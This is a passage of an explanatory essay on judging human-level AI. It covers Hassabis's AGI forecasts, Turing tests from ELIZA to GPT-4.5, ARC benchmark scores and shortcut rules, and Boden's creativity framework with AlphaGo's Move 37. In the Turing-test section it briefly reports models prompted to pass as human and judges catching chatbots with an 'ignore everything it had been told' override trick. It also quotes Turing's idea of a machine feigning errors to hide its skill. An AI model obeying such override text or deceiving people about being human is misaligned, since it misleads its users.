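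Between January and October 2026, the early end of his range moved earlier by more than two years and the late end by more than six. In the 2026 statements alone, AGI appears to be getting much closer. But the October range lies entirely within the one he gave in January 2025, so the change looks more like a return to an earlier opinion.

The reasons he gave at Stanford were that AI agents and their use of tools had become useful in people's daily work that year, and that several things he had expected later had already arrived. 澎湃新闻 links the October forecast partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also heads. In February the company reported that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of proteins binding to other molecules. This would be weak support for a forecast of AGI, because Hassabis describes AlphaFold as a specialised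 system, and better drug design is little evidence that a machine can learn continually or plan for the long term.

The list of missing abilities had not become much shorter either. *Google DeepMind CEO, Demis Hassabis, on AGI by 2030*, Kostov's summary of a mid-2026 interview, lists world physics, memory, consistency and continual learning as still unsolved. Researchers have worked on some of these for decades. This does not rule out the forecast, because an ability may stay on such a list until shortly before somebody solves it. But since the list is a poor measure of progress, outsiders have little by which to judge the date.

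### After the mathematics of autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem in mathematics, according to the mathematician Olle Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). Hassabis's forecast of two to three years appeared about two weeks later, but neither 澎湃新闻 nor Kanchwala reports that he gave these results as a reason for it. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that one of the company's unreleased models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hassabis does not appear to have publicly revised his dates or criteria since then.

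The proof doesn't meet Hassabis's main demand, because he had used this conjecture as his example of a question that a machine should be able to come up with, and the machine only answered it. Within a week, a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI must lack creativity because no AI had posed a question of that quality. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026), he called this moving the goalposts. That criticism may be fair to make of people who thought of the objection after the proof, but Hassabis had published his months before.

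His version has a different weakness, which is that the importance of a question can take decades to become clear. A machine might already have posed one as good as Riemann's without anybody knowing. Until someone finds a way to judge new questions sooner, the fact that no machine has posed a famous one is only modest evidence that machines can't pose good ones.

### His stake in the answer

Hassabis still chairs Google DeepMind and heads Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Investors and recruits are more likely to be interested in such companies if they believe AGI is near. In August he told staff in a note that it was close at hand. Nolan reported that Google's next flagship model was months late at the time and that prominent researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. At Stanford, Hassabis suggested that some people in the industry might have ulterior motives for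 their confident predictions, such as raising money, and the same caution applies to his own predictions.

His criteria also suit him in some ways. At Davos he warned against using AGI as a marketing term and criticised OpenAI. A high standard makes it harder for a rival to claim it reached AGI first, and one based on scientific discovery favours his own laboratory, whose most celebrated work is AlphaFold. Scientific discovery is also what he personally wants from AGI. In October he said he hoped to work out the next level of physics with such a system and some great human scientists.

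On the other hand, he has applied these criteria to his own company's models and said they fail. Other researchers can run an Einstein test and check the answer without relying on his word. His predicted dates require more trust, because they presumably depend partly on unreleased systems that only Google's staff can examine.

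## Is fluent conversation a sign of human-level intelligence?

The conversation test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 is easier to run than an Einstein test, for which researchers would have to train a model from scratch on old documents. Turing's test needs only a judge, a volunteer, a machine and a way to exchange typed messages. Language models now pass the usual version, but how they pass is a good reason not to treat fluent conversation as strong evidence of human-level intelligence.

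### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, exchanges typed messages with the other two, and has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

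Most researchers now use a simpler version of the Turing test. The judge talks to a person and a machine, both of which claim to be the person, and the machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so a machine passes if judges pick it as the person in about 50% of games.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was separate from the test's pass mark, though the two are easily confused. A machine that only just fulfilled the prediction would still be identified correctly by most judges.

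Turing chose typed messages so that looks and voices wouldn't matter. His sample questions cover poetry, chess and arithmetic. Asked to add 34,957 to 70,764, his imaginary witness pauses for 30 seconds and gives an answer that is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he writes later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes to hide its skill at arithmetic, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise give it away.

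Turing also conceded that the game could be unfair to machines. A person pretending to be a computer would fail at once because of slow arithmetic, and a machine might think well but in a way that no judge would mistake for human. He therefore meant a pass to count in a machine's favour without treating a failure as proof that it couldn't think.

### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a chatbot of about 200 lines. The program looked for a keyword in what the user typed, swapped the pronouns and put the result into a ready-made sentence. A user who typed "I am worried about my exam" might get the reply "Why are you worried about your exam?" Nothing in the program represented exams or worry. Minsky told NOVA that Weizenbaum got the idea from an aunt whom the neighbours considered wise. When they brought her their family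 troubles, she would listen for a while and then say, "Yes, things like that happen."

A public contest in 1991 showed how far this method could go. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, had set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test, with smaller prizes each year for the best attempt. Shieber, who refereed the first contest, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Ten judges, all members of the public, spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass a real Turing test, so they limited each conversation to one topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile".

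Five of the ten judges took the winning program for a person. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, had used ELIZA's methods and chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic so that nonsense would seem in character. When a judge asked for a joke that could lift the clouds, the program produced a stock line about the weather, then followed with a question about why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun". It turned a question ending in "aren't you?" into "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?" Three judges took Cynthia Clay, a volunteer who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about him.

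Shieber compared Weintraub's trick to that of PARRY, an earlier program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its transcripts beside those of real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart. Paranoid patients often ignore questions or change the subject, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Even expert judges are a weak safeguard if a program can imitate someone who isn't expected to make sense and the judges can't question it themselves.

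Minsky despised the contest. According to Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003), he posted a notice online in 1995 offering $100 to the first person who could get Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize" and end "this obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Loebner replied that he would end the contest only when somebody won the gold medal. Since Minsky would then owe the winner $100, Loebner issued a press release naming him as a co-sponsor.

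Minsky also disliked the test itself. In a 2013 interview quoted in *The Turing Test Trail to Turmoil* (Culpepper, 2015), he called it "a joke" and said that Turing had never intended it to decide whether a machine was really intelligent. This is only partly fair to Turing, who did want his game to replace the question of whether machines think. But Minsky was right about the contests, and at least one winner agreed with him. Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, objected in an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating" that Turing's game "relies solely on the ability to fool people" (University of St Andrews, *The problem with the Loebner Prize*).

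### Controlled tests of language models

The first large tests of language models used an easier design, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In an online game called Human or Not, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of those against a bot. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, allowed five minutes. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time. The weakness of this design is that a judge has no human to compare the machine with and may give everyone the benefit of the doubt.

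Jones and Bergen (2026) removed that weakness in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers, who played 1,023 games. In each game, the judge had five minutes to message a person and a machine on a split screen, and then chose which was human. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge could ask about four questions.

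All the language models received a prompt telling them they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. In some games, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 also received a persona, with instructions to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human, and includes a later set of 15-minute games.

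| System | Persona | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 | yes | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 | no | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Over both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of games, so they were right only 27% of the time. That is far below the 70% in Turing's forecast, though the result came about 25 years later than he expected. The judges weren't all guessing at random, since they usually spotted ELIZA, a weak program.

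Five minutes is very short, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games in which everyone had to keep talking for 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Both models with the persona passed again. GPT-5 scored 59%, lower than GPT-4.5, but the model and the time limit both changed, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Llama 3.1 is a better guide to the effect of the longer time limit because online workers judged it at both lengths. Its share fell from 65% to 56%, which could easily be chance.

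Other studies have found much the same in different settings. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were correct in 17 of 36 games, though 36 games are too few to rule out a moderate ability to spot the machine. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real group discussions with artificial ones and picked out the real ones 61% of the time, which is better than guessing but would offer little protection against a forum full of bots.

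### Why a pass proves so little

The persona raised GPT-4.5's share of wins from 36% to 73%. The researchers had only told the model how to behave, which didn't change its knowledge or its ability to reason. Since the win rate doubled when the model changed its style, such as by using slang, it can't be mainly a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o's result also supports this conclusion. Without a persona, it won 21% of its games, about the same share as ELIZA, even though GPT-4o can explain a poem or write a working program and ELIZA could only rearrange what people typed.

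The judges' questions help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They explained their verdicts by the style of the writing far more often than by signs of intelligence. Some decided ELIZA was the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. One of the most reliable reasons for choosing a witness as the human was that the witness didn't know something any AI should know. The same reasoning had counted against Cynthia Clay in 1991, but now it usually gave the right answer.

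In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He explained that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by displaying knowledge. Even "humanlikeness" may overstate what the test measures. If judges choose a machine over a real person in 73% of games, the machine must fit their idea of a person better than actual people do. That idea will change as people get used to chatbots, and the same model could then score quite differently.

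Results also depend on who is judging. Students were harder to fool than online workers, possibly because they could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Knowing a lot about language models didn't make people better judges. The most successful judges typed nonsense or used known tricks to get a chatbot to break its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Weintraub had suggested typing gibberish to catch his own program, but the 1991 rules forbade it.

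Jones and Bergen defend the Turing test against the charge that models pass it with simple tricks. They argue that a machine may fail for a superficial reason, but to pass it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. Their argument is reasonable, since ELIZA relies entirely on tricks and never came close to 50%. To do better, a model has to follow the conversation, stay in character and answer questions that nobody prepared it for. No machine could do this reliably before language models, and a researcher in 1990 would have been right to find it astonishing.

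A machine can converse fluently while falling well short of human-level AI. GPT-5 passed the 15-minute test, although *A Definition of AGI* rated it far below a well-educated adult. Models can also discuss saucepans fluently but fail to pick one up. Because such systems now routinely pass the short version of the test, a pass is weak evidence of human-level intelligence.

### The case for a longer and harder test

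Defenders of Turing can reply that a few minutes of small talk is a poor version of his idea. He wrote that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and he compared the game to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands a subject or has only memorised it. In his example, an examiner asks a machine about the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" in its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The machine agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's cheerful Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

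These answers draw on knowledge of poetic metre, the weather, what people find flattering, and the typical case a phrase suggests. Such knowledge is very close to what Minsky meant by common sense. A machine would have very little room to bluff if an expert could question it for several hours and follow up every weak answer. Passing such a test would be much stronger evidence of human-level intelligence than any result so far.

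Nobody seems to have run such a test. In May 2026, Jones and Bergen still listed conversations of an hour or more, expert judges, rewards for accuracy and practice with feedback as future work. The largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), collected 72,191 judgements across six tasks, only one of which was conversation. The others included describing images and estimating colours.

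Even a long conversation would miss some abilities. In *Re: Turing Test question*, an exchange with Loebner, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that a rigorous test would probably have to include dealing with real objects. He suspected that a machine would need this ability even to pass a thorough typed test. Language models without bodies have since passed short typed tests, but Harnad considered a one-night typed test too easy, so their success doesn't refute him. An afternoon's conversation also can't show whether a machine would learn a new job over several months, as Hassabis's demand for continual learning would require.

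A machine could also fail a harder test of this type for reasons other than low intelligence. An expert might catch it because it answered too quickly or knew too much law. Turing's oral exam avoids this problem. He noted that it is the imitation game without the human competitor, so an examiner could question the machine for as long as necessary without asking it to pretend to be a person.

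## Can machines learn abstract concepts, and how is that measured?

Researchers test a machine's grasp of an abstract concept by asking about cases it can't have memorised, much as Turing's oral examiner would. A program that writes "on top of" under photographs of cups on tables may have learned only what such photographs usually look like. If it has the concept, it can also say which of two made-up shapes is on top in a drawing unlike anything in its training data. The concept "same" is harder, because a pair of identical triangles and a pair of identical tunes are alike only in that the two items in each pair match.

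### How a program learned what an arch is

Patrick Winston, a doctoral student of Minsky's at MIT, wrote one of the first programs that learned a concept of this kind. The program, described in his 1970 thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, turned a drawing of toy blocks into a network of parts and their relations. A teacher gave it a series of drawings, each labeled as an arch or not.

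The first drawing showed two upright bricks with a third lying across them. The program stored everything it could describe: the two bricks stood upright, supported the third, and did not touch each other. It had no way to determine which of these facts mattered.

In the next drawing the third brick lay on the ground, and the teacher said this was not an arch. The program compared the two descriptions, found that the support was missing, and changed "the posts support the top" to "the posts must support the top". The following drawing showed the top in place but the posts pushed together. This was not an arch either, so the program added that the posts must not touch. The last drawing was an arch with a wedge on top, and the program replaced "brick" in its description of the top with a broader class that covered both shapes.

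Winston called the rejected drawings near misses. If the teacher had shown only ordinary arches, every one would have had a gap between the posts, and the program couldn't have determined whether the gap was essential or a coincidence. A single drawing without the gap showed that it was essential, because nothing else important had changed. The method depends on a teacher who chooses examples carefully. A heap of rubble isn't an arch either, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program couldn't identify which difference disqualified it.

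Winston supplied the relations "supports" and "touches" himself, so the program learned only how to combine concepts it already had, and it could not have handled a curved stone bridge.

Other researchers of the 1960s had approached abstraction through puzzles. Thomas Evans, also at MIT, wrote a program that answered intelligence-test questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised puzzles in which the solver had to say what distinguished six drawings on the left from six on the right, such as "large versus small" or "inside versus outside". Modern models that take images as well as text still do badly on Bongard's puzzles, but Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, conclude from earlier studies that the models have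 more trouble seeing the drawings than reasoning about them.

### Chollet's coloured grids

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. By this definition, a person who plays decent chess after 50 games is more intelligent, at least at chess, than a program that needs five million games to reach the same level. Even if the program later becomes far stronger, Chollet would say that its developers had bought the skill with data and computing power, a phrase that *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) quotes.

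Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of 1,000 puzzles that he designed by hand. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell is one of ten colours, and an answer with a single wrong cell scores nothing. Solving the puzzles requires no language or schooling, only basic ideas about objects, numbers and space that Chollet considered close to innate in people.

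LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, describe a puzzle with three example pairs. In each pair the output is twice as wide and twice as tall as the input. Here is the same rule on a smaller grid, with letters for red, blue, green and yellow:

```
Input      Output

R B        R B G R
G Y        G Y Y B
           B Y Y G
           R G B R
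```

The top left quarter of the output is a copy of the input. In the top right quarter, red has moved from the left corner to the right, which could mean that the pattern was either rotated by 90 degrees or mirrored. It was rotated, because green is now next to red in the top row, where a mirror image would have blue. Going clockwise, each quarter therefore holds the input rotated by another 90 degrees.

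Some people who tried the original puzzle used reflections anyway, and others copied the input four times without turning it. On the small grid, the reflections would put the right colour in 12 of the 16 cells. Such mistakes are easy to make because an ARC puzzle shows only correct examples and no near misses, so a solver can reach the test with a wrong rule that happens to fit the examples.

ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the puzzles much harder, mainly by requiring the solver to combine several rules, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. One reason for the change, according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is that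 developers can train on material aimed at a fixed set of puzzles until the scores become meaningless. The new format also lets the score reflect how many actions a player needs compared with people, which is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of right answers.

A player of these games can also change one thing and see whether the result still works, as Winston's teacher did. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), the agents try short batches of actions and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out.

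### The scores from 2020 to December 2026

For five years most programs scored under 20% on the first version. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) still found GPT-4 far behind people on a simpler set of similar puzzles. Scores jumped at the end of 2024, when Chollet and colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, which writes out a long line of reasoning before it answers. Its best score was well above the 64% that people averaged on a somewhat easier set.

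The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, also holds yearly contests for programs that work offline on limited hardware. The latest results came out on December 4, 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September figures for the third version of the tests. Where a row has two ARC-AGI-3 scores, the first is for the model keeping only its own notes between moves, and the second is for the model keeping its full working.

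| Date | Version | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | Best contest entry | about 54% | Beger and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | 1 | o3 preview, low and high effort | 76%, 88% | Beger and colleagues |
| 2025 | 2 | Contest winner | 24% | Faisal |
| Dec 2026 | 2 | Contest winner | 91% | Faisal |
| Sept 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | Contest winner | 73% | Faisal |
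| Dec 2026 | 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81% (notes only) | Faisal |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70%, 100% | Faisal |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 50%, 97.5% | Faisal |

The most capable models scored close to 100% on the original ARC by October 2026, according to LeGris and colleagues. The average test-taker gets about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, so the contest winner is well ahead of a typical person there too. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, which means that people have solved every game, not that the average player scores 100%. A more useful comparison is that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

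The cost of running these tests varies widely. The foundation's *Leaderboard* page lists a computing budget for contest entries of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. GPT-6 Astra's two best runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost roughly $26,000 and $19,000, each for the whole test. With notes only, the model cost less to run at higher effort. At medium effort it scored 39% and cost $48,000, because it made many more moves.

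The double scores suggest that the test measures a model's setup as well as its ability. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the same model, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. A person who forgot their plan after each move would also do badly at these games, so the higher scores are probably the better guide to what the models can work out. The lower scores are better for comparing companies because every model runs in the same setup.

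Some programs have done surprisingly well on the ARC tests using methods that have little to do with general intelligence. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learned nothing. It kept a map of the game states it had reached and systematically tried actions it hadn't tried yet. On an early preview of ARC-AGI-3, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than the leading language models of the time. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that searches for short rules without a neural network. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Faisal mentions a third system that scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2 with 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

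None of these programs came near the top scores, but they show that a program can get a middling score with very little general ability. Even the 91% came from a system entered in a contest for this one kind of puzzle.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can also get the right grid for the wrong reason. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Melanie Mitchell and two colleagues, introduced a set of puzzles that makes this easier to detect. The set covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and tests each with 30 problems that most people should find easy.

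Mitchell's group then gave the 480 problems to three models and asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that used the intended concept, those that fitted the examples through a different pattern, and those that didn't fit. When four researchers classified the same sample independently, they agreed about 85% of the time.

In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Models receive the colours as numbers, which are arbitrary codes. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. If the row is 3, 5, 8, this rule returns 5, which is the middle number, and the model gets full marks. If the row is 3, 8, 5, the rule would also return 5, although the middle number is 8. No person looking at the picture would think of sorting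 the colours by their codes.

The model o3 was more accurate than people, at 77% against 73%, but about 27% of its correct answers relied on an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind another 19% or so of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, people would roughly match o3, though that seems unlikely.

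The models also received numbers, while the people saw pictures. People might well sort numbers too if they had only numbers, but nobody has tested this. Mitchell's group reply that they are disputing the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails whatever people would have done. That is right, but it leaves open whether the machines are unusually prone to shortcuts or just received a format that encourages them.

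In a small follow-up, the group replaced each digit in the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with a symbol such as an ampersand or a question mark. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, but GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the first version and from 23% to 15% on the second. Some of its skill evidently depended on the digits, probably because it had seen so many ARC puzzles written that way.

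Accuracy can also understate a model's grasp of abstract concepts, because the model may find the rule and still draw the wrong grid. When o3 got the puzzles as pictures and could use image-processing tools, it produced the correct grid for only 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%.

### Using the same rule in other ways

Someone who has grasped a rule can do more with it than solve the next example. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether AI models could use a rule in five other ways: writing a program for it, judging whether new pairs of grids followed it, inventing an example, repairing a broken example, and working backwards from an output to a possible input. The three strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84–89% of the standard ARC puzzles. The five models in the study passed every use on only 21–58% of the puzzles, depending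 on the model.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five uses. A model that passed each use 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. In the more telling failures, a model wrote a correct program for the rule and then misjudged an example that the program would have got right. People who can state a rule sometimes make the same mistake, but the researchers didn't test people on the five uses, so there is no human rate for comparison.

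They also wrote 50 new puzzles, on which the models passed every use only 1–8% of the time. This fits the suspicion that familiarity had helped the models with the old puzzles, which some of the developers had reportedly used in training. But the new puzzles were probably also harder, and most of the models ran at low effort. All five models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which may do much better.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, checked for shortcuts by testing each rule on more grids. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best freely downloadable model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A conventional test with one grid per puzzle would have given it a score of about 63% without showing how inconsistently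 it applied its rules.

That 23% is still far more than luck would produce, since a model with a 63% chance on every grid would get ten in a row only about 1% of the time. The model must therefore have had a dependable rule for many puzzles. Its success varied by concept. It solved 83% of the grids about finding a centre, but only 36% of those about "same and different" and 33% of those about counting, both of which small children learn early.

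The researchers also examined the numbers a model computes while it reads a puzzle. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar patterns even when they looked quite different. Puzzles that shared a concept such as "inside" produced less similar patterns. The models therefore seem to form real abstractions, though not quite the ones the test's designers intended. Nobody has yet shown that the models use these patterns to get their answers.

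A small network trained only on these puzzles got all ten grids right in 2% of the puzzles when it had three examples of each rule, and in 58% when it had 24. It could learn most of the rules, but it needed eight times as many examples. A measure of final skill alone would not show that need, which bears directly on Chollet's definition.

### People take shortcuts too

A defender of the machines can point out that people's rules are often sloppy. LeGris and colleagues studied the wrong answers that more than 1,700 people gave to ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, they started with a program for the correct rule and had a language model make small changes until the program produced the same wrong grid a person had drawn. This worked for about half the answers. The altered programs were usually simpler than the correct ones, and about a fifth of them fitted some of the examples but not all.

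In one of the study's puzzles, the solver must colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which works in the first two examples but fails in the third. People had apparently settled on a rule early and not checked it against all the examples. The two language models in the study made the same sorts of mistake, and they simplified more when they had less time to reason. For the model versions that were more accurate than people, a program did little better than guessing at telling the models' errors from human ones.

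This is good evidence that shortcuts alone don't disqualify a machine from having concepts, since they would disqualify people too. But it doesn't completely answer Mitchell's group, because LeGris and colleagues looked at wrong answers, while Mitchell's group looked at right ones, where the score doesn't show that a shortcut was used. People and models also found different puzzles hard, which suggests that they arrive at similar mistakes through different processes.

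### From one puzzle to another domain

In 2026 Hassabis still listed learning a new game, his example of transfer, among the things language models couldn't do. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need, so that item should probably come off his list, at least for small puzzle games and models that can retain their intermediate reasoning.

Its result is much better evidence of abstraction than a high score on the original ARC, because the rules of each game were new to the player and counting actions penalises blind searching. It is harder to say how much of the skill came from training on similar games, because OpenAI hasn't described that training.

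Learning a new game quickly also differs somewhat from transferring a concept to a new domain. In ARC, the solver applies a rule from three grids to a fourth, or from one level of a game to the next, and both stay in the same domain. Models have done worse at wider transfer. GPT-5.2 lost about a sixth of its score on the first version of ARC when symbols replaced the digits, and o3 lost far more when the grids were turned into pictures. Newer models may have closed those gaps.

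A more direct test would use a design from psychological studies of human learning. One copy of a model would first play a game that depends on some idea, such as trapping an opponent, and then learn a card game or a negotiation that depends on the same idea. Another copy would learn only the second task. If the first copy learned it in fewer attempts, the difference would measure transfer. ARC scores don't include this comparison.

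## What would show that a machine is creative?

Anyone who wants to treat creativity as a marker of human-level AI first has to say what would count as creative, because there is no answer key for a new joke or a new theory of gravity. An ARC puzzle, by contrast, is easy to score because its designer already knows the rule.

### Three ways to have a new idea

The standard definition of creativity comes from Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. A random row of piano notes would not qualify, even though it is new, because it has no value. A correct tax return is valuable but unsurprising, so it would not qualify either.

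An idea can be new to the person who has it or new to the world. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who, never having read *Macbeth*, compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl has still been creative. By the same reasoning, a program that derived relativity without having learned of it would be creative even though it added nothing to physics, while a program that repeated Shakespeare's line from its training data would not be.

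Boden describes three ways creative ideas arise, one of which is combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. For example, cartoonists drew Ken Livingstone, the first elected mayor of London, as a newt, and the joke worked because readers knew he was fond of newts. Any computer can pair ideas at random, but finding a pair with a link that people enjoy or learn from is hard and requires broad knowledge.

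Another way to be creative is to explore a conceptual space, Boden's term for a style of thinking with its own rules, such as the limerick or a branch of chemistry. A poet who writes a good new limerick has found something the rules always allowed. David Cope's program Emmy, which composed in the manner of Bach or Vivaldi, explored musical styles in much the same way.

The deepest way to be creative is to transform the conceptual space, so that people can think what they couldn't think before. In Newton's physics, time was the same for everybody, and the idea that a moving clock runs slow made no sense. Einstein gave up the assumption of a universal time in 1905.

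Programs could already change their own rules when Boden wrote. Some made random changes to a set of rules for drawing pictures, then varied the best results again, but a person had to choose those results because the programs couldn't judge them. Boden thought it was relatively easy to make a program change its rules, but hard to state human values clearly enough for a program to apply them.

### Move 37

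AlphaGo's most famous move is an example of exploration. The program played it on March 10, 2016, in Seoul, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. The move, its 37th, was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Lee's stones were on the fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played on the fifth. Go tradition held that a stone there is too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence over the centre, according to *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*. The commentator Michael Redmond placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he thought somebody had entered the move wrongly, according to *what was so great about move 37*.

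Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The program could make this estimate because it had learned how people play. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* explains that the program first studied thousands of expert games, then played against versions of itself to learn what wins. Move 37 looked very unlikely for a human but good for winning.

The move's low probability alone shows little about creativity. About 325 points on the board were still empty, and most were bad moves that a professional would almost never have chosen. AlphaGo's move fits Boden's definition because it was also strong, and AlphaGo won the game. Lee had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but he said the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Two games later, he played a move that AlphaGo also rated at 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win.

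AlphaGo did all this without changing a rule of Go or choosing its own goal. But for human players the move was closer to a transformation, because they had traditionally ruled out a class of moves that turned out to be playable. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous autumn, said that tradition and teaching did not hold the program back, according to Google Arts & Culture. A machine can therefore upset a human style of thought simply because it never fully adopted that style.

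### The Lovelace tests

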